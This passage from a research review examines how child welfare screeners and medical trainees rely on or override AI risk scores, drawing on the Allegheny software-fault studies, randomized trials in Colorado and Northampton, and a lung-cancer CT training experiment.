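The proxy problem also affects training, because practice usually comes with feedback. The 2022 workshop paper sketches two exercises for social workers. In one, they decide historical cases with the AI's prediction and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the model's score and learn how close they came. The researchers used the sketches to explore what workers would need to learn, and did not plan to develop full training for the Allegheny tool.

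The first exercise requires someone to choose what counts as a correct decision. Kawakami and colleagues warn in the workshop paper that existing measures of performance use the model's own target, which assumes that workers should learn to act as the system would. In the boy's case, a trainee given such feedback would learn that she should have accepted the 3. After enough cases like his, she would override the score less often, and her measured performance would improve while some children became less safe. The guessing exercise avoids this problem because its correct answer is the score itself. The trainee learns how the model behaves and still has to decide for herself whether to follow the score.

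Participants in the 2023 experiment also explained their decisions. From these explanations, Kawakami and colleagues concluded that the novices used the case narratives to learn when to rely on the AI and when not to, which fits the researchers' definition of critical use.

Participants' explanations are only moderate evidence of how they decided, because someone can reject a score on instinct and find a reason in the narrative afterwards. Researchers could check by giving two groups the same case and score but changing one detail of the narrative for one group. If participants use the narrative to judge the score, those who read that a grandmother has moved in to help should be more willing to disregard a high score.

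Novices can also use the narrative without reading it well. Callers can be mistaken or malicious, and domain expertise should matter most in interpreting their accounts. A novice and an experienced social worker might both say they overrode a score because of the caller's story, even if only one of them understood what it meant.

### Resemblance as a measure of skill

The novices' change counts as an improvement only if experienced workers disagree with the AI in the right cases. Suppose the workers at two agencies override 30 of every 100 scores, and 24 of those 30 are misleading at the first agency but only 6 at the second. Novices who copied the workers exactly would learn something useful only at the first agency, because at the second they would reject 24 sound scores along with the 6 misleading ones.

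Experience alone may not make workers good at overriding scores, because Allegheny County's screeners rarely learn what happened to a family. They may still catch many misleading scores, but showing this requires evidence about their decisions, not just their job titles.

Comparing novices' and workers' decisions case by case is a stricter test of resemblance than comparing how often they override scores. If each group overrides 30 scores in 100 but chooses its cases independently, both will override the same score in only about 9 cases. Even if the groups override low, middling and high scores at the same rates, they could still disagree about most of the families whose scores they override.

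Even a close match between novices and experienced workers would have two possible explanations. The practice may have taught novices part of what experienced workers know. Or the workers' pattern may require little professional knowledge, because most people with some practice using the tool would want to override a low score when the narrative is alarming. In the second case, the result would be better evidence about experience with a tool than about domain expertise. Testing how novices read the narratives, separately from how they use the score, would help distinguish the two explanations.

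### A task with a correct answer

Medical diagnosis allows a more direct test, because doctors can eventually establish whether a patient has the disease. He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. They later retitled their paper from *Tool and tutor?* to *Tool and Trainer?*, and the figures here come from the later version, which covers two experiments with 576 trainees, all new to reading scans.

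All the trainees attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In one version of the workshop, an AI system outlined the suspicious spot in the lung, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as the spot's volume. In the other, the same instructor taught the same cases without the AI's output. They then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant and rated their confidence in each answer.

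Half of the 30 scans showed cancer, confirmed by laboratory examination after surgery. The other half showed benign spots that had not changed significantly in three years of follow-up. The AI was right on 25 of the scans and had an AUC of 0.92, well above the 0.76 of the Allegheny and Catalan models. The researchers warned the trainees who used the AI that it could be wrong.

The first experiment randomly assigned 336 trainees to four groups of 84. The last column shows the average gap between each trainee's confidence, converted to a scale from 50% to 100%, and their accuracy. A smaller gap means better calibrated confidence.

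| When trainees had the AI | Accuracy on 30 scans | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 13.6 points |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 10.2 points |
| While classifying the scans only | 75.5% | 7.6 points |
| Both times | 81.3% | 6.2 points |

Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop, which lasted less than half an hour, did better on the 30 scans than those who never had it. Neither group had help with those scans. The difference was small, at 3.2 percentage points, or about one more scan in 30, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 6.3 points. The trainees who had the AI in the workshop also had confidence closer to their accuracy.

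Among participants who had the AI while classifying the scans, those who had also trained with it rejected 15.5% of its right predictions, compared with 22.8% for those who had not. They followed 34.5% of its wrong predictions, compared with 33.3%, a difference well within chance. Training with the AI therefore reduced under-reliance but left over-reliance about the same. The trainees were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones only because they accepted more of the right ones. They showed no improvement at catching the AI's mistakes, though a small improvement would have been hard to detect with only five mistakes in the set.

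In a second analysis by He and colleagues, trainees who had trained with the AI rejected more of its wrong predictions, 81.2% against 70.5%. That analysis counts the AI as predicting cancer only when its estimate was at least 95%. The number of observations implies that this rule made the AI wrong on 13 scans instead of 5. At least eight of the 13 must be cancers for which the AI displayed a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw an estimate of 90% and answered "malignant" would count as having rejected a wrong prediction, although she had agreed with the estimate she saw. The result is therefore weak evidence that training helped people to resist bad advice.

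No group beat the AI, either. A participant who copied all of its predictions would have been 83.3% accurate, two percentage points above the best group's average.

The second experiment is closer to practice on the job. It divided 240 other trainees into three equal groups, none of which had the AI for the last 15 scans. The first group never had the AI and classified 77.8% of those scans correctly. The second had its help with the first 15 scans and then reached 87.7% without it. The third had seen a pared-down version in the workshop, with only the outline and the probability, and reached 82.4%. Confidence became better calibrated in the second group but not in the third.

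The trainees in the practice group had attended only a lecture and a short workshop, but they were already selective about which of the AI's predictions they rejected. While they had its help, they rejected 75.6% of its wrong predictions and 13.8% of its right ones. He and colleagues think the trainees learned by comparing the AI's predictions with their own reading of each scan.

The study also gives a reason to be careful about training people to think alike. He and colleagues simulated panels of three trainees from the same group who decided each scan by majority vote. A panel gains most when its members make different mistakes. In the first experiment, panels of trainees who never had the AI scored 5.1 points less than they would have if their errors had been independent. The shortfall was 6.4 points for panels of trainees who had the AI only in the workshop, although these trainees were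 individually more accurate on average. If a screener and her supervisor had learned the same pattern of disagreement with a score, the supervisor would be less likely to notice when the pattern was wrong.

The cancer experiments show that novices can learn to rely on an AI more accurately within a few hours, but the hotline differs in important ways. A screener's decision can change what happens to a child, whereas the trainees were judging spots that were cancerous or not regardless of their answers. The trainees saw the same scan that the AI had analysed, so the experiments did not test whether people can use information the model lacks. The trainees also had medical backgrounds and a highly accurate AI, and the ten top scorers in a group of 336 could expect a cash prize of about $29.

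In child welfare, no single record can confirm a judgment the way a laboratory result can. Guerdan and colleagues suggest using several imperfect outcomes together, and agencies may hold data on confirmed abuse, repeat reports, foster placements and hospital stays. If practice made novices override low scores more often for children who later went to hospital with injuries, and no more often for other children, that would be much better evidence of learning than if novices simply came to decide like experienced workers.

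## Do experienced child welfare workers catch wrong scores?

It is hard to check whether experienced child welfare workers reject the scores that are wrong, because no one knows what would have happened if they had decided differently. In Allegheny County, a software fault caused screeners to see many wrong scores for more than a year after the AFST was introduced. Researchers later calculated what the scores should have been, which let them examine how screeners had responded to the wrong ones.

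### The fault and the test

The first version of the tool combined two models, one that estimated a child's risk of removal from home and one that estimated the risk of a new report to the hotline. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child on the referral. If any child's removal score reached 18, a "mandatory" flag appeared, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the referral out (close it without an investigation).

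The scores were wrong because some of the live database queries that fed the models returned zero when the true value was higher, so a family with four earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from corrected data. Most of the errors were small. Some differences were not caused by the faulty queries, since people's roles in a case can change after the call, for example when a different adult turns out to be the alleged perpetrator.

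Suppose two referrals both show a score of 13. That score is correct for the first family, but the second family's corrected score is 18 because the query missed its earlier reports. Screeners who follow only the displayed score will be equally likely to investigate either family. If they also use other information, they should be more likely to investigate the second.

The screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family in the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. But the tool showed neither the reasons for its score nor the data behind it, so a screener could not see that it had counted a history of four reports as zero.

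De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. Overall, their decisions followed the corrected scores, which they never saw, more closely than the displayed ones.

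Workers screened in 66% of all referrals with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those that should not have had one. If the corrected score is the standard, the over-reliance rate is 57% and the under-reliance rate is about 34%. Workers therefore rejected wrong flags about nine percentage points more often than right ones.

The evidence for that difference is weak because wrong flags were rare. The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reexamined the episode in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They counted 41 wrongly flagged referrals and 891 rightly flagged ones in a slightly smaller sample. With only 41 referrals, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger, because more than half of the 10,946 referrals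 in the later sample had such scores.

### Did screeners detect the errors?

A screener can avoid being misled by a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong. If she decides to investigate because of the family's history and a worrying story from the caller, she would do so whether the screen showed a 13 or an 18. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the screeners did not know about the fault. They compensated for it, but apparently without recognising that the tool was broken.

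Accounts differ on when screeners see the score. Cheng and Chouldechova describe screeners receiving it before making a recommendation. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe them making a recommendation first and then running the tool. If screeners recommend first, they can make a good decision about a family whose score is too low without judging the score at all.

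De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, among referrals whose corrected score called for a flag, the share screened in rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterward. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar rise, from 65% to 77%. The fault had hidden the flag in 1,958 of these 2,849 referrals, but the share screened in was about the same whether or not the flag appeared, so the flag can't explain most of the increase. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that many families whose flag was hidden still had fairly high scores on display, or that the tool's arrival made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

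The fault also did not affect families at random. A false zero could only remove history from families that had some, so the families whose scores were too low probably had longer records than most. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case.

Their regression compares referrals with the same corrected score, while accounting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for underscored families as for other families with the same corrected score. If screeners had only undone the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. The underscored families must have looked more worrying in ways the corrected score did not capture, so part of the screeners' apparent skill at catching errors reflects which families the error affected.

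The investigations partly support the screeners' decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the underscored ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who visit families never see the score, so it could not influence them directly. However, they do know the family's history, and acceptance for services is a professional judgement, not a record of harm. These figures also cannot show how many children in need the screeners turned away.

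Screeners treated scores that were too high much like correct scores, except in the highest range, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found somewhat fewer investigations. In the later regression, the odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged referrals as for comparable referrals with correct scores and no flag (p = 0.02, above the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01). The wrongly flagged families were also less likely to receive services or have an earlier case reopened. Fogliato and colleagues saw this as a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it.

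This hint is consistent with the earlier finding that workers followed wrong flags less often than right ones. For example, screeners might investigate 45% of a certain kind of family without a flag, 57% of the same kind of family with a wrong flag, and 66% of riskier families with a correct flag. They would be distinguishing between right and wrong flags, but wrong flags would still lead them to investigate 12 more families in every 100.

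### Why workers say they override

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021, after the county had repaired the fault. The workers said they based their decisions mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which it was made, which helps explain how people could make sound decisions despite a misleading score.

In one case, the workers overrode a high score that seemed to result mainly from the model counting a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the workers chose to investigate because the caller described worrying facts about a relative visiting the family, and the model had no data on that relative. A screener also disregarded a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have started a new life.

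Workers were especially wary of scores inflated by repeated reports. Separated parents sometimes report each other during a dispute, and each report can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise retaliation, whereas the model receives only the number of reports.

Some screeners also made a game of guessing the score before it appeared, which one of them called gambling. This habit could help them notice an odd result. For example, a screener who expects a 17 because of a long family history and sees a 9 has a reason to look again. But this skill comes from experience with the tool, and a person might learn it without knowing much about child abuse.

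Most of these examples are reasons to discount a high score, but screeners handled the fault best when it made scores too low. The fault was a misreading of facts already in the county's records, while the workers described facts the model never had or could not interpret. The fault therefore tests whether workers can do without a correct summary of the records, but it provides little evidence about whether they are right to dismiss a high score because of a custody dispute.

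The interviews can't show whether the overrides were correct either, because Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the families afterward. Several reports from an angry parent may be retaliation, but they may also be true.

### Senior and junior screeners

If professional experience helps people catch wrong scores, the most experienced screeners should do it best. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the 76 screeners into three groups:

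- 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool and 300 after it
- 16 junior screeners, who had started after the tool's introduction and handled at least 300 referrals
- 49 temporary screeners, a category that covered everyone else

Senior screeners screened in more referrals than junior ones at every displayed score. Around a score of 13, which was about average, the raw gap was roughly 12 percentage points. Some of that gap came from differences in the referrals and supervisors. It fell to about 6 points when Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for the number, age and sex of the alleged victims and perpetrators, the number and types of allegations, whether the law obliged the caller to report, the month and the supervisor.

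The junior screeners' decisions also followed the score a little more closely than the seniors' did. One extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for a senior screener and 1.1 for a junior one. Over the whole scale, from 1 to 20, the increase is roughly 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Temporary staff followed the score about as closely as seniors, although many of them had used the tool less, so reliance on the score did not consistently fall with experience.

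Neither result means that senior screeners were better at finding errors. A screener with a lower threshold for investigating will investigate more families whose scores are too low, but also more families whose low scores are correct. To show better detection, she would have to distinguish between these two groups better than her colleagues do.

Cheng and Chouldechova had both the displayed and the corrected scores for the period up to July 2018, so they could check whether workers caught wrong scores. They compared the chance of an investigation when the displayed score was too low with the chance when the same displayed score was correct. For referrals without a flag, the two were nearly identical.

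| Screeners | Rise in investigations when the score was too low | Change when the score was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | +13.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Junior | +14.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Temporary | +14.0 points | −1.5 points |

None of the changes in the last column differed reliably from zero, and the small differences in the middle column could easily be due to chance (p = 0.91). Suppose seniors investigate 40 of every 100 families whose displayed score is correct. Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates then imply that juniors would investigate about 33. Among families with the same displayed score who should have a higher one, seniors would investigate about 54 and juniors about 48. Seniors would reach more of the underscored families, but only because they investigate more families whether or not the score is correct.

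Flagged referrals gave one hint that senior screeners did better. When the score was too high, the county investigated a smaller share of the referrals that seniors had handled, by about 5 percentage points. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that seniors may be better at making the case to a supervisor for closing a referral. But the three groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.24), and there were only 1,494 flagged referrals.

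De-Arteaga and colleagues had left open whether screeners could compensate for the fault only because they had learned the job without a score. The junior screeners had never done this job without the AFST, and they compensated about as well as the seniors. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true difference could be several points in either direction, but they rule out a large advantage for the seniors on underscored referrals without a flag.

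Junior screeners are new to the hotline but not necessarily to child welfare. Five of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had previously been caseworkers, and some newcomers in the earlier data may have had similar careers. The senior and junior screeners therefore differ in screening experience, but most of them may have had considerable domain expertise.

How cases were assigned could also distort the results. Average scores were almost the same for all three groups, but supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. If those cases were more serious in ways not recorded in the data, senior staff would investigate more often even if they used the same threshold as everyone else. Cheng and Chouldechova say they studied patterns of decisions, not their quality.

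### Race and the algorithm

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions of workers at the same hotline with those of a hypothetical agency that investigated every child on a referral with a score of 15 or more and no others. They chose 15 because the tool labelled scores of 15 or more as high risk, and because this cut-off would have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did. The table shows the share of children screened in.

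| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Algorithm alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The gap between Black and white children was smaller with workers than with the algorithm alone at every cut-off the researchers tried, although a cut-off of 15 gave nearly the largest gap. Most of the narrowing came from workers screening in fewer Black children, about 2,400 fewer than the algorithm would have. They screened in only about 400 more white children. Many of their disagreements with the algorithm widened the gap, so they were not simply adjusting for race. In interviews, workers said they looked at each case as a whole and allowed for the tool's limitations.

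The comparison probably overstates how much workers corrected the scores they saw. Cheng and colleagues simulated the algorithm with corrected scores, even for the months when screeners saw faulty ones. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault tended to understate risk on referrals involving Black children and was more likely to overstate it on those involving white children. The scores screeners saw were therefore less unequal than those in the simulation. When Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the displayed scores, the algorithm alone had a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 for the workers. Their sample and racial categories differed, but the result suggests that a large part of the 11-point reduction came from the fault.

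It is also unclear how much of the narrower gap is due to expertise. Workers already had a gap of about 11 points before they had any score, so they could have avoided most of the algorithm's disparity just by working as before. Experience within the job made no visible difference either, since Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that the role of race varied between senior, junior and temporary screeners.

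Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as correct if neither happened. The workers reduced the racial gap, but their decisions were less accurate by this standard.

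The researchers acknowledge that this standard relies on proxy outcomes that the decision itself can change, and their interviews indicated that workers had other goals. So neither the lower accuracy score nor the smaller racial gap proves whether workers made better or worse decisions. If many of the 2,400 Black children needed help, screening them out was a mistake even if it made the totals more equal.

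Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan studied how decisions changed when workers received the AFST, rather than how decisions would change without the workers. A 2023 version of the study found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening, case openings and removals, according to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026).

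A tool can reduce disparity in workers' decisions while workers reduce disparity in the tool's. In the table, workers using the tool have a smaller gap than either the workers or the algorithm alone. However, the fall from 11.3 points to 9 is modest, and Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool's arrival. The papers also differ on whether the county began to investigate more. Cheng and colleagues' figures rise for both groups, De-Arteaga and colleagues report a steady rate of about 45%, and Fogliato and colleagues report a fall from 63% to 57%. The papers count different units and exclude different referrals, so small changes over time deserve little weight.

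### A county that had scores only in the morning

All these Allegheny studies compare decisions that differed in more than the score. Haim and Vaithianathan looked for a cleaner comparison in a large county in the western United States. Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met in the morning or afternoon to discuss up to four referrals in an hour. From December 2021, only the morning teams could display a risk score like the AFST's, because of a limitation in the county's case management system.

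If similar referrals reached both sessions, the time of day would divide them almost at random. Haim and Vaithianathan used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child on one referral. They conclude that the score made teams less likely to screen in low-risk referrals. When teams did screen these in, the score made them more likely to choose a less intrusive assessment over a formal investigation. In the model with the most controls, teams that used the score screened in low-risk referrals about 9 percentage points less often. The study found no corresponding increase in screen-ins for high-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often.

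Haim and Vaithianathan write that unreliable timestamps kept them from separating morning and afternoon sessions before the tool arrived. They therefore could not compare how decisions in the two sessions changed when it arrived, although they present the study as that comparison. This weakens the design, because the comparison would have removed any lasting difference between the sessions. Only the sessions after the tool's arrival can be compared, and these differed in the types of callers and allegations they received. Morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, a difference in the opposite direction from the reported effect. Supervisors could also choose whether to open the score, so the teams that used it may have differed from those that did not.

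The display used a colour for each risk category, and Haim and Vaithianathan also compared referrals just above and just below each boundary between categories. Teams screened in more referrals and ordered more formal investigations just above the boundary between orange and red than just below it, although the families on either side had almost the same estimated risk. The other three boundaries had no such effect, and at the lowest one teams screened in slightly fewer referrals on the higher-risk side. The red label may have influenced trained staff, but one positive result among several tests could also be chance.

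Staff in this county took part in screening only a few times a month, and their familiarity with it varied. Haim and Vaithianathan think that less experienced workers may rely more on the score, but they did not test this. Their study is evidence on whether a score changes decisions, but they did not look for wrong scores, so it does not show whether workers catch them. Agencies can measure a score's effect on decisions more reliably by assigning scores to staff at random.

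### The missing lay comparison

None of these researchers gave the same referrals to lay people, so their studies can't show how people without training would have decided them. This matters most for the software fault, where screeners did well with underscored families when the records were correct and available to them. Four earlier reports and a worried teacher might also alarm a careful person with no background in social work, so it is unclear whether the screeners needed professional knowledge or only access to the file.

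Researchers could test this by giving lay participants the call notes, family records and faulty scores from the fault-affected referrals, with the families' identities disguised. If lay participants also chose to investigate underscored families about 14 percentage points more often than correctly scored ones, catching this kind of error would not require a social worker. If they followed the score instead, the difference between them and the screeners would be the first direct estimate of what the screeners' training and experience contribute.

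## What happened when social service staff were randomly given AI advice?

If an agency randomly chooses which families get a score, the families with and without one should otherwise differ only by chance, so any reliable difference in what happens to them comes from the score. Researchers have run such trials in child protection agencies. Another trial gave caseworkers at nonprofit organisations suggested answers to questions about food benefits.

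Each trial randomized who got advice, but trained staff worked in both groups, so the trials can't show whether expertise changes the effect of advice. Testing that would require four groups: social workers and lay people, each with and without the score. If the score raised social workers' accuracy by 10 points and lay people's by 4, the 6-point difference would be due to expertise or something else that sets social workers apart. A trial of social workers alone would show only the total gain of 10 points.

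### A lottery among families in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Grimon and Mills analysed 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. A computer assigned each household to have a score or not, and the household kept that status if someone reported it again. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool. Vaithianathan and colleagues developed it, and Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes this study.

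Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to decide which families to investigate. After someone read out the full allegation, one member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For families in the score group, the screen showed a score like the AFST's for each child and displayed the highest most prominently. A chart showed the predicted chance of removal within two years, which was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The screen did not show the reasons for a score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision.

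The model had an AUC of 0.76 and mainly used information about the family's past contact with the agency. Workers could look up nearly all of this information themselves, and they also knew the current allegation, which the model did not use. Managers encouraged workers to check the model's score but did not require it, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases that had one.

Trainers had warned the teams against basing decisions on the score alone. State law requires an investigation when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. It also rules out an investigation when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the score is 20.

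### Fewer injuries without more investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Injuries are closer than court orders to what child protection workers want to prevent, although many injured children were not maltreated. The researchers counted six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies and visits related to drugs or alcohol, and combined them into a harm index.

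The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children in the score group than in the control group (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on it than other children. Injury admissions were 21% lower in the score group, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the control group, though this difference on its own narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). About 0.6% of children in the score group were in the worst 1% of the index, compared with 1.5% in the control group (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned this test in advance.

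The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit beforehand, but not how to combine them. Most of the alternative methods they tried gave similar results. The weakest result was for a simple count of visits, which fell by 13% (p = 0.10). The score did not detectably change how often people reported the children again or how many entered foster care. The evidence that the score reduced harm is therefore fairly good, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

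The teams achieved this while relying very little on the score, by the usual measure of reliance. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it. Without the score, they were about as likely to investigate children the model rated as high risk as those it rated as low risk, and showing them the score hardly changed that.

With the score, teams chose different children to investigate at a given level of risk. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group (p ≈ 0.07). No investigator visited these children because of that referral, so the most likely explanation is that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe. Among families the teams chose to investigate, caseworkers, who did not normally see the score, found an injured child in about 11% of cases when the team had the score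 and 6% when it did not.

The change was clearest among children with scores of 16 to 20. When teams did not see the score, the children they investigated had less hospital-recorded harm in the previous six months than the children they did not investigate. This difference disappeared when teams saw the score, although they could not see medical records in either case.

Better selection reduces total harm only if investigations protect children. If a team investigates 30 of 100 children and replaces a safe child among the 30 with one in danger, the 70 it leaves out will have fewer injuries, but the total will fall only if the investigation prevents some of the endangered child's injuries. The trial suggests that investigations did protect children, since harm fell across the whole score group.

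Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on information the model lacked. The teams' notes partly support this. When teams had the score, mentions of siblings or custody and the use of words such as "new" or "prior" each became 4 percentage points more common. Almost all of the reduction in harm was also among complicated referrals, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the researchers chose the word lists themselves, and mentioning custody slightly more often doesn't show that the teams reasoned better about it.

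### Black children with low scores

Teams without the score investigated about half of the Black children in the trial and about 30% of the others. The gap was largest among children with below-median scores. Grimon and Mills report a gap of 60 percentage points there in their main text, but the regression in their appendix implies about 43. For teams with the score, the same regression implies a gap of about 2 points, so teams did move toward the score for these children.

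But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had little more than 20 members. The result also depends on the method. When the researchers added information on race from hospital records, the estimated fall was about half as large, and chance could explain it. Chance could also explain the result of the analysis they had registered in advance, which used the full range of scores instead of dividing children at the median. Across all scores, the gap fell by 13 points, with a margin of error of more than 20 points.

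If the effect is real, professional judgement alone had led to many investigations that the recorded history did not support, and a score helped to correct this. The researchers found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, but with so few children they could have missed a considerable increase.

The score group also had smaller gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families, but none of these reductions was statistically reliable. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four reductions together, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how their statistical software ran the test.

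### Would following the score more closely have helped?

The teams relied little on the score, even though high-scoring children went on to suffer more harm on average. Grimon and Mills used two hypothetical comparisons to test whether the teams should have followed the score more.

In the first, a rule replaces the workers by ranking the children by score and selecting the top 30% for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. No agency used this rule, and state law would not have allowed it, so the researchers estimated its results from the children whose teams had no score.

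| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the harm that occurred | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| Workers did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumptions favour the rule because they count a benefit for every extra child who would be investigated under it, but no loss for the children it would leave out. Nobody knows how much an investigation helps, so the researchers tried a wide range of benefits. They measured harm in hospital visits, which could not fall below zero for any child.

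Even so, the rule did not clearly do better than the teams that had the score. Harm to children was slightly lower with the teams as long as the assumed benefit of an investigation was below one standard deviation, which is about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not, but this gap could be due to chance. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the teams would have done better by deferring to the score entirely. It also does not establish that the teams did better than the rule, although Grimon and Mills tend to suggest that they did. Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than the teams did.

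The second comparison is with a smaller change, in which the county would have kept the teams but required an investigation for the very highest scores, much as Allegheny County's high-risk protocol makes investigation the default. This would have helped only if the teams were not investigating some high-scoring children who later came to harm.

When teams did not have the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the score, the figure was only 0.1. These teams had not investigated more of the children who scored 20, so they must have chosen better which ones to investigate. Requiring them to investigate every child with that score would have added many visits and prevented little further harm.

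This is the trial's best evidence against under-reliance, but it rests on a small part of the sample, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It also measures how much harm the children suffered rather than how much a visit would have prevented, so a child with average harm might still have benefited greatly from an investigation.

Both comparisons test whether children would have been better off if staff had relied on the tool more or less. This is arguably more useful to an agency than a rate of over-reliance or under-reliance, which neither comparison gives because the tool made no yes-or-no recommendation.

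### Supervisors in Northampton County

In a second trial, staff did move their decisions toward a risk score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' cases came with the score and the usual records, and others with only the records.

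When staff had the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams of about five | Supervisors |
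| Their task | Choose which families to investigate | Choose which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Change at high scores | No more investigations | More services and foster placements |
| Change in repeat reports | None detected | Fewer |
| Other evidence on harm | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | None reported |

The supervisors' task may explain part of the difference. A family's history probably matters more when someone is deciding how closely to watch a case than when a team is deciding whether a phone call describes abuse. The Colorado teams also had to satisfy legal criteria that have little to do with history. In addition, 30% of the Colorado children with the top score had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

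The roles differed too. A supervisor can act alone on a prediction, while a member of a Colorado team had to persuade several colleagues. But the counties also differed in their staff, families and models, and two trials are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

The fall in repeat reports suggests that the Northampton supervisors were helping the right families, but extra foster placements could also explain it. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported, so reports could fall even if some of those children would have been safe at home. Comparing repeat reports among children who stayed at home would help separate the two explanations.

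Repeat reports are also a noisy measure of harm. In the Colorado trial, reports from police fell by 12.5% in the score group and reports from schools rose by about 8%, but neither change was reliable. Hospital records for the Northampton children would be a useful check.

The extra placements also make errors harder to count. If the Northampton score predicts removal from home, as the Colorado one does, then showing it to supervisors made some of its predictions come true. Auditors would later find that high-scoring children often entered care, and might overestimate the model's accuracy by counting placements that the score had helped cause.

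### How teams talked about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which capture the discussion that most records of child welfare decisions leave out. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. Teams were randomly assigned to see risk scores or not, so only some of the referrals had one.

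Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also worked on the transcript study, ran the Douglas County trial. It was separate from Grimon and Mills's trial, although both took place in Colorado with similar tools from the same developers. According to Grimon and Mills, the Douglas County trial randomized each team on each day, rather than each family, so a family could have a score at one meeting and none at the next. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small and too disrupted by COVID to show whether children were better off.

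In the transcripts, caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. This is somewhat reasonable, because a team learns little from a middling score that would outweigh a detailed allegation. In Douglas County, every score below 9 meant a chance of removal under 5%, while a score of 20 meant a 35% chance.

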